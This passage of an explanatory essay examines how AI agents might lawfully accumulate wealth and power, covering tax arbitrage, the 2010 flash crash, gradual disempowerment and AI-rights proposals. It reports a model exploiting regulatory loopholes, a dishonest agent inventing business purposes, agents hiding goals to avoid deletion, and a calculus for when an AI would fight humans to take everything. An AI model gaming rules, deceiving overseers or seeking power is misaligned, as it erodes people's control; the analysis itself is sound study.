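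An agent could also search for the best arrangement more thoroughly than a team of lawyers. Suppose a corporate group has four companies, one to own its patents, one to make its sales, one to lend it money and one to hold its shares. If it can put each in any of 200 countries, it has 1.6 billion combinations to consider. Current models already show some ability to do this kind of search. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave a fairly small model goals to pursue in simulations based on real regulations. It found about 61 percent of the loopholes that people had already identified, and it adapted when the researchers closed one. The model may have encountered some of these loopholes in training, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would do with a new law.

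Running more companies would also become cheaper. Moving profit to a subsidiary is worthwhile only if

profit moved > yearly cost of the subsidiary ÷ difference in tax rates

Suppose lawyers and accountants charge $20,000 a year to maintain a subsidiary whose tax rate is 20 percentage points lower than its parent company's. The company has to move at least $100,000 of profit there each year to break even. If an AI agent did the work for $2,000, the company would need to move only $10,000. The cost of professional help, which is mostly the cost of human time, keeps most small firms from copying Apple.

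### What the company still needs

Even a company with no staff depends on things that governments can reach.

| Need | What ties the company down | What it can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | They need land, power and chips, and a government can seize them | It can quickly move rented computing, but not its own buildings |
| Banks | They must identify the people behind an account, and dollar payments usually pass through American banks | Any country whose banks other banks trust |
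| Customers | They live under their own country's laws | It can leave a market and lose the sales |
| Courts | Someone has to enforce its contracts where the other side has assets | Many business contracts can name the law and court |

An AI-run company would need working courts and trusted banks to keep its fortune safe, and many of the places with the fewest rules lack them. It could still choose a well-run small state that wants the money. The company couldn't offer jobs, as Apple did in Cork, but a 1 percent tax on $10 billion of annual profit would bring in $100 million a year, which many small islands would find hard to refuse.

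### Rules that look past the paperwork

Learned Hand, the judge in the Alcoa case, wrote in 1934 that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible. He still ruled against the taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory. She had created a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it six days after founding it. The US Supreme Court agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) that the company had no purpose except to avoid tax, so the lower rate didn't apply.

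Many countries now have a general anti-avoidance rule based on a similar idea. American law since 2010 has usually required that, apart from tax, a transaction meaningfully change a company's position and have a substantial purpose. Since 2019 EU countries have had to ignore arrangements that aren't genuine and exist mainly to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. Because these rules don't list forbidden tricks, an agent gains little by finding a new one. But they leave ordinary companies less sure of what they owe, and someone has to examine each suspicious arrangement. A dishonest agent could also easily invent a business purpose for every subsidiary, though an honest one would have to give its real reasons if a tax inspector asked.

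Economic-substance rules test what a company does in a place. Since 2019, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Jersey and others have required companies in certain industries to have adequate staff, spending and premises there. These rules discourage empty head offices because staff and premises cost money. They would work less well if officials accepted that an AI-run company needs no staff. If officials insisted on staff, the company could hire a few people with little to do. In either case, the number of employees would no longer show where the work happens.

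### Laws that follow the customer

A government can regulate sales to its own residents, whatever country the seller is based in. Portland's taxi rules applied to rides in Portland, regardless of where Uber was incorporated. Since 2015 the EU has charged value-added tax on digital services at the rate of the customer's country, and its privacy law covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. This is probably the most reliable of the counter-measures, because an agent can't get around such laws by moving itself or its profits, and they don't depend on any human limit.

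Its weak point is that it's hard to enforce against a company with nothing to lose in the country. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, tens of millions of euros for collecting photographs of Europeans. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the EU's privacy law doesn't apply to it. A company that wants European customers has more to lose, because a government can block its payments or its app.

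### The minimum tax and its American exemption

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less in some country, it owes

(15% − its tax rate there) × (profit there − an allowance for payroll and physical assets)

At 15 percent, the tax on Apple Sales International's €16 billion profit in 2011 would have been roughly €2.4 billion before the allowance. The low-tax country may collect it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and then other countries where the group operates. A tax haven therefore gains nothing by charging less than 15 percent, as long as some other country will collect the difference.

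The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies in this way. In January 2026 the countries behind the agreement exempted groups with an American parent from both back-up taxes, starting that year. Ireland can still charge an American group 15 percent on its Irish profits. But if the group moves profit to a country that doesn't collect the minimum itself, no other country can use these rules to collect the difference.

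The United States has its own tax on foreign profits, but it lets a group average its foreign tax rates. A group that pays 28 percent on half of its foreign profit and nothing on the other half averages 14 percent, which is generally high enough that it owes nothing more under the American tax. Many of the largest AI developers are American, so the exemption covers many of the companies most likely to run large numbers of agents.

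Apple couldn't have avoided the €750 million threshold by splitting itself into more subsidiaries, because the rules count all the companies in a group together, based on ownership and the group's accounts. But companies with unrelated owners could each earn €700 million a year and stay below the threshold, even if copies of one agent ran them all.

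## Rules that assume human speed, numbers and attention: stock markets after 2010

The €750 million threshold for the minimum tax makes sense only if companies with unrelated owners make their own decisions, as companies run by people generally do. Many other rules rely on an unstated human limit, meaning a bound on human speed, numbers, attention, memory or lifespan. Stock markets show what happens when such a limit disappears. By 2010 computer programs did most of the trading in American shares, and regulators have been adapting the rules since a crash that May.

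### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because of Greece's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. (The CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices futures markets.) The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary, which gives this sequence:

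1. Waddell & Reed's program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before.
3. All this trading raised the volume, so Waddell & Reed's program sold faster.
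4. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
5. Many firms' programs stopped trading automatically because prices had moved too far, so few buyers remained.

The E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. CME Group's futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. But some individual shares were still falling. Accenture, a large consulting firm, briefly sold for a penny a share, while other shares sold for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 of the strangest trades.

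Waddell & Reed had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account. The firm took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in that sale, but 20 minutes to sell the same number on 6 May.

CME Group (2010) disputed the blame placed on this sale, which was an ordinary hedge and made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini trading. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), the data company Nanex found that the program waited for buyers to come to it and sold most of its contracts after the price hit bottom. The official figures partly support this, since the program sold only about 35,000 contracts before the low. But over those 13 minutes, long-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program's sales alone were enough to account for that gap.

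Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing about $200 million of sell orders that he planned to cancel. The CFTC held him at least partly responsible, though he had switched off his main program shortly before the steepest fall. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". This seems right, although the market might well have got through the day without the big sale.

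### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, installed new software in the summer of 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the old program on. The old program also no longer had the counter it used to detect when an order was filled.

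On 1 August the old program received 212 customer orders and kept buying and selling for them without stopping. It made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

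People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up, but the monitoring screen gave no alarm and didn't display the firm's limits. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old program there too.

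### How regulators repaired the market

**Trading pauses** came first. Within about five weeks of the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 percent in five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, so in 2013 exchanges began replacing this rule with "limit up–limit down", which blocks trades that are more than a set percentage above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the limit is usually 5 percent. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The system became permanent in 2019.

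A five-minute pause gives people time to check whether a price is real. CME's five-second pause was too short for that, but it let programs and fast traders send new orders. CME Group told regulators that the E-Mini had dropped 12.75 points in the half second before the pause and rallied more than 40 points after it. This is good evidence for pauses, but it comes from one event. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a later version, in which traders can enter, change and cancel orders for a few seconds before trading resumes.

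Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times across 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. In March 2020, a separate rule halted the whole stock market for 15 minutes on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

**Pre-trade checks** block orders that exceed set limits before they reach an exchange, replacing the clerk who might once have noticed an absurd order. Before the crash, the SEC had proposed a rule requiring brokers to run these checks. It adopted the rule in November 2010 and began enforcing it in July 2011, so the rule was already in force when Knight broke it in 2012. Knight's chief executive had to certify that the firm's controls complied, but he didn't notice that the statement he signed failed to say so.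 Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

During a trading error at Citigroup in 2022, automatic blocks worked much better than warnings that relied on someone reading them. A trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The trader also got 711 warnings in a pop-up window, but could dismiss them after seeing only the first few lines. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

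**The ban on spoofing** makes it illegal to place an order intending to cancel it. Congress passed it in July 2010, and it helps make an order a reliable sign that someone wants to trade. People could bluff in the old trading pits too, but Sarao's programs changed or replaced his orders 19,000 times in one day. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first trader criminally convicted of spoofing, and he got three years in prison. In 2020 JPMorgan paid $920 million over eight years of spoofing, about five of them after the ban took effect. It is hard to say how many traders the ban deters.

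**Deliberate delays** stop the fastest traders from exploiting prices that are a moment out of date. IEX, an exchange the SEC approved in 2016, delays orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. During the delay, it updates the prices of certain waiting orders. A human trader wouldn't notice the delay, which only protects slower programs from faster ones. IEX has stayed small. The New York Stock Exchange tried the same delay on one of its smaller markets in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

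**Frequent batch auctions** would go further. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them all at one price. Being slightly faster would help a trader only if news arrived just before the auction:

share of news a faster trader can exploit = speed advantage ÷ time between auctions

With a speed advantage of a ten-thousandth of a second, the share is 0.1 percent. In a later study of the London Stock Exchange, Budish and two colleagues estimated that ending races between fast traders would cut one measure of trading costs by 17 percent. But no major stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with such auctions, and in 2020 Taiwan's exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading.

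Regulators also had trouble finding out what had happened in the 2010 crash. They took nearly five months to publish their joint report, as the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) shows. The SEC ordered a shared record of all orders in 2012, but brokers didn't begin reporting to it until 2020.

These repairs were possible because every order passes through a broker and an exchange, either of which can block it. No comparable intermediary handles all leases, lobbying letters or company purchases.

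### Six human limits

Rules in many other fields rely on human limits. The table gives one American example for each.

| Human limit | Rule or practice that relies on it | How an AI agent could escape the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An investor has five business days to disclose a stake above 5 percent in a listed company | It could build stakes in many companies before the first disclosure |
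| Number of actors | Until 2025, parcels worth up to $800 entered the country duty-free | It could arrange millions of small shipments |
| Attention | People can usually watch others in public, because following someone for long costs a lot | It could follow thousands of people through cameras and records |
| Memory | Old court records are public but hard to collect | It could compile everyone's records and never forget them |
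| Lifespan | Death divides fortunes among heirs, and the state may tax them | It could run a company that never dies |
| Fear of prison | Executives who knowingly certify false accounts face up to 10 years in prison | It can't go to prison, and the executive who signs may honestly believe its figures |

The parcel exemption failed without AI agents being involved. As online shops sent more small parcels directly to customers, duty-free shipments rose from about 139 million in 2015 to over 1.3 billion in 2024. Each parcel was as harmless as before, but together they let large retailers avoid customs duties, and the government ended the exemption.

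In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a tracking device to a suspected drug dealer's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search, mainly because the police had physically attached the device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito preferred a different reason. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because following a car for a month would have required a large team. The constitutional rule in *Jones* restrains only the government. A company's agent could generally track a competitor's lorries using cameras on its own land, although some state privacy laws might limit how it used the recordings.

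Inheritance limits fortunes over long periods, though less than it seems to, because rich families use trusts to avoid tax and keep their money together. Suppose a fortune grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, and every 30 years its owner dies, the state takes 40 percent and three children share the rest. After 90 years each heir has about two thirds of the original sum. A company growing at the same rate would have 81 times its original sum, because it wouldn't die or owe estate tax. When its human shareholders died, only their shares would be split up, and an agent running the company would still control all its assets.

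### When the law speeds up too

Kolt distinguishes three roles AI agents could play in the legal system. They would be subjects of law, because their actions can comply with it or break it. They would be users of law, because they need contracts and courts. They would also help make and enforce law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally.

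In each role, agents could weaken a human limit. As subjects of law, they might not care about penalties such as having their assets confiscated or being switched off. Kolt adds that developers may not want to build in penalties that would cost them money. As users of law, billions of agents could make small, fast decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. As lawmakers, they could change rules faster than people can learn them, or demand precautions that no human could take. These are predictions about agents far more capable than today's.

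Officials could respond by using AI to enforce every rule against everyone. Today they have time to punish only some offences, and Kolt thinks people benefit from this. If AI detected every minor offence, civil disobedience would become almost impossible, and people could be punished before they could challenge a bad law in court. Total enforcement would also do little to stop agents from gaining wealth and influence lawfully. It would put their human competitors at a disadvantage, because people would be fined for every late form and an agent that never broke a rule would pay no fines.

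Laprise (2025) argues in *The Perils of Legal Scale-Invariance* that lawyers tend to respond to a flood of AI-related cases by processing them faster, which makes decisions more mechanical and less attentive to the facts. She wants "scale-aware law", which recognises when more of the same conduct has become a different kind of conduct. She thinks judges in common-law countries can already do this when they decide how far an earlier ruling extends.

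In 1983 the Supreme Court let police use a radio beeper to follow a car on a single trip. In *Jones*, five justices were willing to treat a month of tracking differently, even though it consisted of many such trips. A court could reason the same way about a hundred small company purchases or five thousand objections to permits. But judges can do this only when someone brings them a case, and a company couldn't easily tell in advance how many lawful purchases a court would allow.

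### Do slow humans slow an agent down?

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that slow human decisions will continue to limit what AI can do, because judges need time to decide cases and clients need time to understand contracts, however fast AI drafts them. Cheaper drafting may also lead to more text. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, and one association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for every page they use at trial.

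*Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) lists laws that reserve certain roles for people. About a fifth of American jobs require a licence or similar certification. Freight trains must have a crew of two, a doctor must make the final diagnosis, and brokers must supervise their trading programs. Such laws could considerably slow an AI-run company that wanted to run railways or hospitals, but they would matter much less to one that sold software.

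Slow human decisions hold an agent back when it can't act without them. If a data centre needs a permit, the agent can't start building until the county approves it, however much computing power the agent has. But slow decisions limit an agent much less if it can wait for many of them at once. Suppose each permit takes two years. A firm that applies for one site at a time gets five decisions in ten years. An agent that applies for 200 sites together could get 200 decisions in the first two years, if the officials have time for them all. If they don't, every applicant waits longer.

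After reporting a large American merger, the buyer usually has to wait 30 days and can then go ahead if the authorities have done nothing. A backlog would therefore help an agent buying companies. Delay also helps a company defending something it already has, such as Google's position as the default search engine during its appeals.

People can also remain in charge without taking much time over their decisions. A law requiring a human signature slows an agent by only a few seconds if the human always signs. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that human involvement won't slow contracts down if people stop checking what they sign, and that their case for keeping humans involved is a value judgement, not a prediction. They expect overloaded judges to take longer or to delegate more to assistants, and some American courts already handle debt cases without a judge in the room. Rinehart similarly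 notes that a legally required human may do almost nothing in ordinary operation.

### Corporations escaped some of these limits first

Corporations don't die or go to prison, they can act in many places at once, and their files outlast any employee's memory. American legislators at first dealt with this by limiting corporations directly. Unlike rules against lying or stealing, New York's 1811 law for manufacturing companies capped totals, letting each company exist for only 20 years and raise at most $100,000.

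Most of these limits disappeared as states competed for companies. In the 1890s New Jersey let its corporations own other corporations, and Standard Oil reorganised there in 1899. In a 1933 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that states had removed the limits because companies could incorporate elsewhere, not because anyone had stopped worrying about corporate power.

Lawmakers instead passed antitrust laws, banned corporate gifts to federal candidates, required companies to publish their accounts, and made some executives personally responsible for what their companies did. Kolt calls the law's record with corporations mixed. Several of these methods also depend on people inside the company. Executives can go to prison, employees can report wrongdoing, and managers eventually retire. A company run by an AI agent would have fewer such people, or none.

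## Whether lawful accumulation could leave humans without control

An AI-run company that kept outperforming its competitors could grow for a very long time. This suggests an argument that lawful accumulation could end in disempowerment, which means that humans lose effective control over the economy, the state or their own future. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent keeps its advantage over its competitors.
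2. It reinvests most of what it earns.
3. Gains of one kind help it make gains of other kinds, as when profits pay for a political campaign.
4. The law doesn't adapt in time, partly because the agent influences it.
5. The people who own the agent's assets stop controlling them in practice.

If all five premises are true, the agent ends up making most of the important decisions and nobody can overrule it. An argument with this many steps can be fragile even if each looks likely. If the premises were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 percent. They aren't independent, though, because an agent with a lasting lead would have more to reinvest and more to spend on politics.

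### How long compounding would take

Suppose an agent controls wealth A, and everyone else owns R. If the agent's wealth grows at a yearly rate g and the rest grows at h, the two are equal after t years, where

A(1 + g)^t = R(1 + h)^t

Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(R/A) / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h))

The table assumes that the rest of the world's wealth is roughly $500 trillion and grows by 5 percent a year. Estimates of the world's wealth vary, but doubling this figure would add only five years to the time needed by an agent whose wealth grows by 20 percent a year.

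| Yearly growth of the agent's wealth | $1 billion becomes 1% of all wealth | $1 billion equals the rest | $1 trillion equals the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 183 years | 282 years | 134 years |
| 20% | 64 years | 98 years | 47 years |
| 60% | 20 years | 31 years | 15 years |
| 100% | 13 years | 20 years | 10 years |

Even 20 percent is very hard to sustain. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, gained about 20 percent a year from 1965 to 2024, one of the best long records of any investor. By then the company was worth about $1 trillion, or 0.2 percent of $500 trillion. Medallion earned over 60 percent a year before fees, but only by staying below its capacity limit.

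The last column shows what happens if many agents act together. A thousand agents with $1 billion each have $1 trillion in total. If they share a goal or make the same choices, they could match the rest of the world in about half the time one of them would need alone.

Rapid economic growth could shorten or lengthen these times, because the formula depends on the gap between the growth rates of the agent's wealth and everyone else's. If AI made everyone else's wealth grow by 30 percent a year, an agent growing at 60 percent would need 63 years instead of 31. But if most of the growth went to the owners of data centres and robot factories, an agent that owned them might double its wealth every year for a while.

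An agent could also gain control with much less than half of the world's wealth. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of Meta's shares but controls the company because his shares carry extra votes. The railways that bought every crossing at St. Louis owned a tiny part of the American economy, but their competitors still had to deal with them. But a very rich agent might control little, since governments can tax it, regulate it or seize its buildings. The dates in the table are for shares of wealth, and control could come much earlier or never.

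### Would one agent stay ahead?

For a single agent, the weakest premise is that its advantage would last. The top score on Vending-Bench 2 passed from one model to another several times in 2026, and a business can usually rent the same model as its competitors. To keep growing at 20 percent for a century while everyone else grew at 5 percent, an agent would need an advantage that nobody could rent, copy or improve on.

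An AI developer that kept its best model for itself might have such an advantage for a few years, and perhaps longer if the model helped build its successor. This is a guess about future systems, and it applies much more to the developer's own agents than to an agent that a small software firm rents.

Whether the agent reinvests its profits depends on whose goals it serves. Owners may want to spend the money, as Medallion's did. *How to Count AIs*, which proposes AI-run A-corps, acknowledges that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. It also suggests that an owner might let successful agents use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. An agent that wanted wealth for itself would pay out as little as it could.

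Taxes also slow compounding. If a government took half of the agent's 20 percent return each year, the agent's wealth would grow by 10 percent a year, and it would need 282 years instead of 98 to match the rest of the world.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans might lose control even if no single agent stayed ahead. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without any AI system trying to gain power. They think that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today mostly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP.

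If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to companies that didn't. Wages would then shrink as a share of the economy, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

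They expect something similar to happen to governments. A state that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens and often listens to them less, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Norway is still a democracy despite earning large oil revenues since the 1970s, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work.

Losses in one area could worsen losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on persuading legislators and the public to let them continue. Remedies can also move the problem to another area. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty, but they then rely on the government for money when it no longer needs their taxes.

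Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people interpret their situation, organise and resist, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious conflict. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives. The backlash against AI companies' money in the November midterms partly supports his argument, though it depended on voters knowing who was paying.

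### Would the law adapt in time?

The law's speed of response has varied. American regulators approved trading pauses within weeks of the 2010 crash, but the exemption for small parcels stayed in place for about a decade while shipments soared, and the Google search case is still unresolved after six years.

If an agent needs 98 years to match the rest of the world, legislators have time to make and correct many mistakes. But if a group of agents needs only ten, legislators have barely more time than one large antitrust case takes. The law is therefore most likely to fail if growth is very fast, or if agents help write it.

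AI systems have already helped write their own rules on a small scale. Kolt notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which guides the model's behaviour, lists several Claude models as authors alongside five employees. Anthropic invited the models to contribute, and the constitution is a company policy, not a law. Kolt also points out that an agent that drafts laws and an agent that decides cases may both run on one of a handful of models. An AI judge that shares the drafter's blind spots is less likely to notice a bad rule.

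### Could the owners take back control?

For now, humans own whatever an agent earns. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* bases its reply to Kulveit and colleagues on this. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to people who own capital. If they do earn wages, these might fall to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly make more copies. If wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

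Competition also doesn't obviously force owners to give up their property. An owner can let an agent make money unsupervised and still keep the profits. The essay's author therefore expects most people to lose influence to a few rich and powerful humans, not to AI systems. If developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, the author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't want. This rough estimate comes from notes written in a couple of days.

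Kulveit and colleagues could best reply that owners may have the right to intervene but earn less if they use it. Suppose half of a country's business wealth belongs to owners who let agents decide everything, and it earns 12 percent a year. The other half belongs to owners who insist on understanding each decision, and it earns 6 percent. After 30 years the careful owners have 16 percent of the combined wealth, though nobody has taken anything from them.

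The other owners still own the remaining 84 percent, so it matters whether they could use that ownership to regain control. A sole owner can stop an agent in an afternoon by changing the passwords. Thousands of shareholders would need to organise a vote, and many of them would be happy with their dividends. They might also have forgotten how to run the business. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process in government, where each decision made without people leaves an institution less able to use human judgement the next time. People eventually lack the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions, even though they still vote and hold office. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it in any institution.

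Formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has no say in how much. But English kings knew they were losing power, because Parliament fought a civil war against one, had him executed and later drove out his son. Human owners would probably also notice if they were losing control, and they would have AI advisers to warn them.

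Those advisers help only if people want to hear the warning. The essay also gives its author's best argument that gradual disempowerment could happen. In this scenario, people come to prefer AI products that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, while those who insist on honest advice become a shrinking minority. Even then, people hand over control by choice. In the version with many agents, the weakest premise is that owners would lose control in practice, because nearly all of them, including those with a great deal to lose, would have to go along with it for decades.

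### Would an agent want that much power?

An agent could have every opportunity to accumulate power and not take it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines mathematical arguments that AI agents would tend to seek power. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore seek some power.
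- Many agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Only the last claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it is much stronger than the others. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

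Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the strong claim. One of them, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that any reward function a designer might want can be rearranged into many harmful ones. (A reward function is the rule that scores an agent's behaviour in training.) But designers don't choose reward functions at random, so the theorem is weak evidence about the agents they will build. He also objects that the agent in such models is clever enough to defeat humanity, yet too simple to understand reasons against doing so.

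His bank example is a weaker argument when the accumulation is lawful, because most people who would refuse to rob a bank would still make an honest, profitable sale. An agent that cares about fairness and the law could make a million such sales without acting against those values. If its principal has told it to grow the business, it has a reason to continue even without a desire for power.

Thorstad could reply that a morally sensible agent would notice where the sales were leading and stop, or ask. That seems right for an agent that tracks its total influence and cares about it. He also says that a threat counts for less if developers can easily fix it. A limit on the assets an agent may manage would be a simple fix, but owners who want to get rich have a reason not to set one.

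### Trading instead of fighting

Some people think that letting AI agents own property would make humans safer. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that agents with economic freedom would usually trade with people instead of fighting them. He imagines an agent of roughly human ability that only wants more paperclips. If it stole them, people might shut it down and it would get no more, but if it could own property, it could buy them. Without legal rights, such an agent has a reason to hide its goals, because the people in charge of it may change or delete it.

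*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to argue that, under current law, humans and human-level AI systems with goals that people don't share are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though fighting badly harms both. The article proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Both sides could then make many small, profitable deals, and each would lose future profits by attacking.

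By the reasoning in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little, and neither would a bare promise of peace. *beyond control the strategic case for ai rights*, a summary of the article, explains that such a peace could collapse after a slight change in the balance of power. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein add that companies and countries already have rights like these, which also reduce the risk of conflict between them.

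A simple inequality shows what this argument depends on. An agent that cares only about its own goals does better by trading if

T / (1 − d) > p × V − C

Here T is what a year of trade with humans is worth to the agent, and d is how much it values next year compared with this one. V is what it would gain by taking everything, p is its chance of winning, and C is what it would lose in the fight. Suppose T is 5, d is 0.95, V is 300, p is 20 percent and C is 50. Trade is worth 100 and fighting is worth 10, so the agent trades. Now suppose it becomes strong enough to win 90 percent of the time, and T falls to 1 because humans have less to offer. Trade is then worth 20 and fighting is worth 220.

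The case for trade is therefore strongest while agents are about as capable as people, which is the situation Barnett has in mind. It weakens as agents become more capable, unless they also come to care about people or about obeying the law.

An agent with side constraints against theft and violence wouldn't fight even if it expected to win. Giving this agent legal rights would mainly let it build up its own wealth. Legal rights might prevent a war but also make it easier for AI systems to end up owning most of the economy.

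### Does trade protect people?

Even a deal that benefits both sides can hurt people who aren't part of it. If an agent pays a landowner four times what a field is worth for farming, the landowner gains, but the farmer who rented the field has to leave. Many sales like this one could lead to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

The economist David Ricardo showed that someone can gain from trading with a partner who is better at everything, as long as the partner's time is limited, but his theory doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an agent can write a report using 50 cents' worth of electricity, and there are always more agents available, nobody will pay a person much more than 50 cents for the same report. Owners of land or shares could still do well, which again suggests that power is more likely to end up with a few rich people than with no people at all.

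### Would rival agents restrain one another?

*How to Count AIs* argues that having many A-corps would make the world safer, because A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have a reason to help stop one that turned against it. This is a good argument about agents that break the law, but it doesn't apply to an agent that follows the law, because the others would have no violation to act against.

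Competition would still restrain an agent that accumulates wealth lawfully, since rivals can undercut its prices and copy its products. One agent is therefore unlikely to end up with everything. But competition doesn't necessarily help people keep their share, because business that one agent loses may go to another. If people own all the competing agents, they still receive the profits, whereas if the agents own themselves, competition divides the wealth among the agents and people may get little of it.

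### When the loss becomes permanent

Even if agents came to own half of everything, humans wouldn't necessarily have lost control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI, or temporarily handing decisions to it, isn't enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as the ability to set goals together and change them later, and notes that humanity has never had a central authority or an agreed set of goals.

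By that standard, voters who can still tax and regulate AI companies are in control, however rich the companies are. *How to Count AIs* lists several options, such as banning AI from critical industries, letting an A-corp grow only as it earns a record of trustworthiness, and requiring developers to use different training methods so that agents don't all share the same goals. Taxing AI companies might also do less economic damage than taxing people, who may work less if they keep less of what they earn.

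*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* predicts that people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have AI's help in dealing with it. It also argues that handing many decisions to AI could be good if the AI has people's interests at heart, because humans often govern themselves badly. But if people hand over decisions irreversibly, they have to be right about the AI the first time.

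Wealth that an AI agent earns lawfully may be harder to take back than wealth it steals. A court can return stolen property to its owner, but nobody else has a claim to money that the agent earned honestly. A legislature could still tax that money. But the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would keep the peace only if AI systems could rely on them, and the more firmly a country protected an agent's property, the harder it would be for voters to take any of it back.
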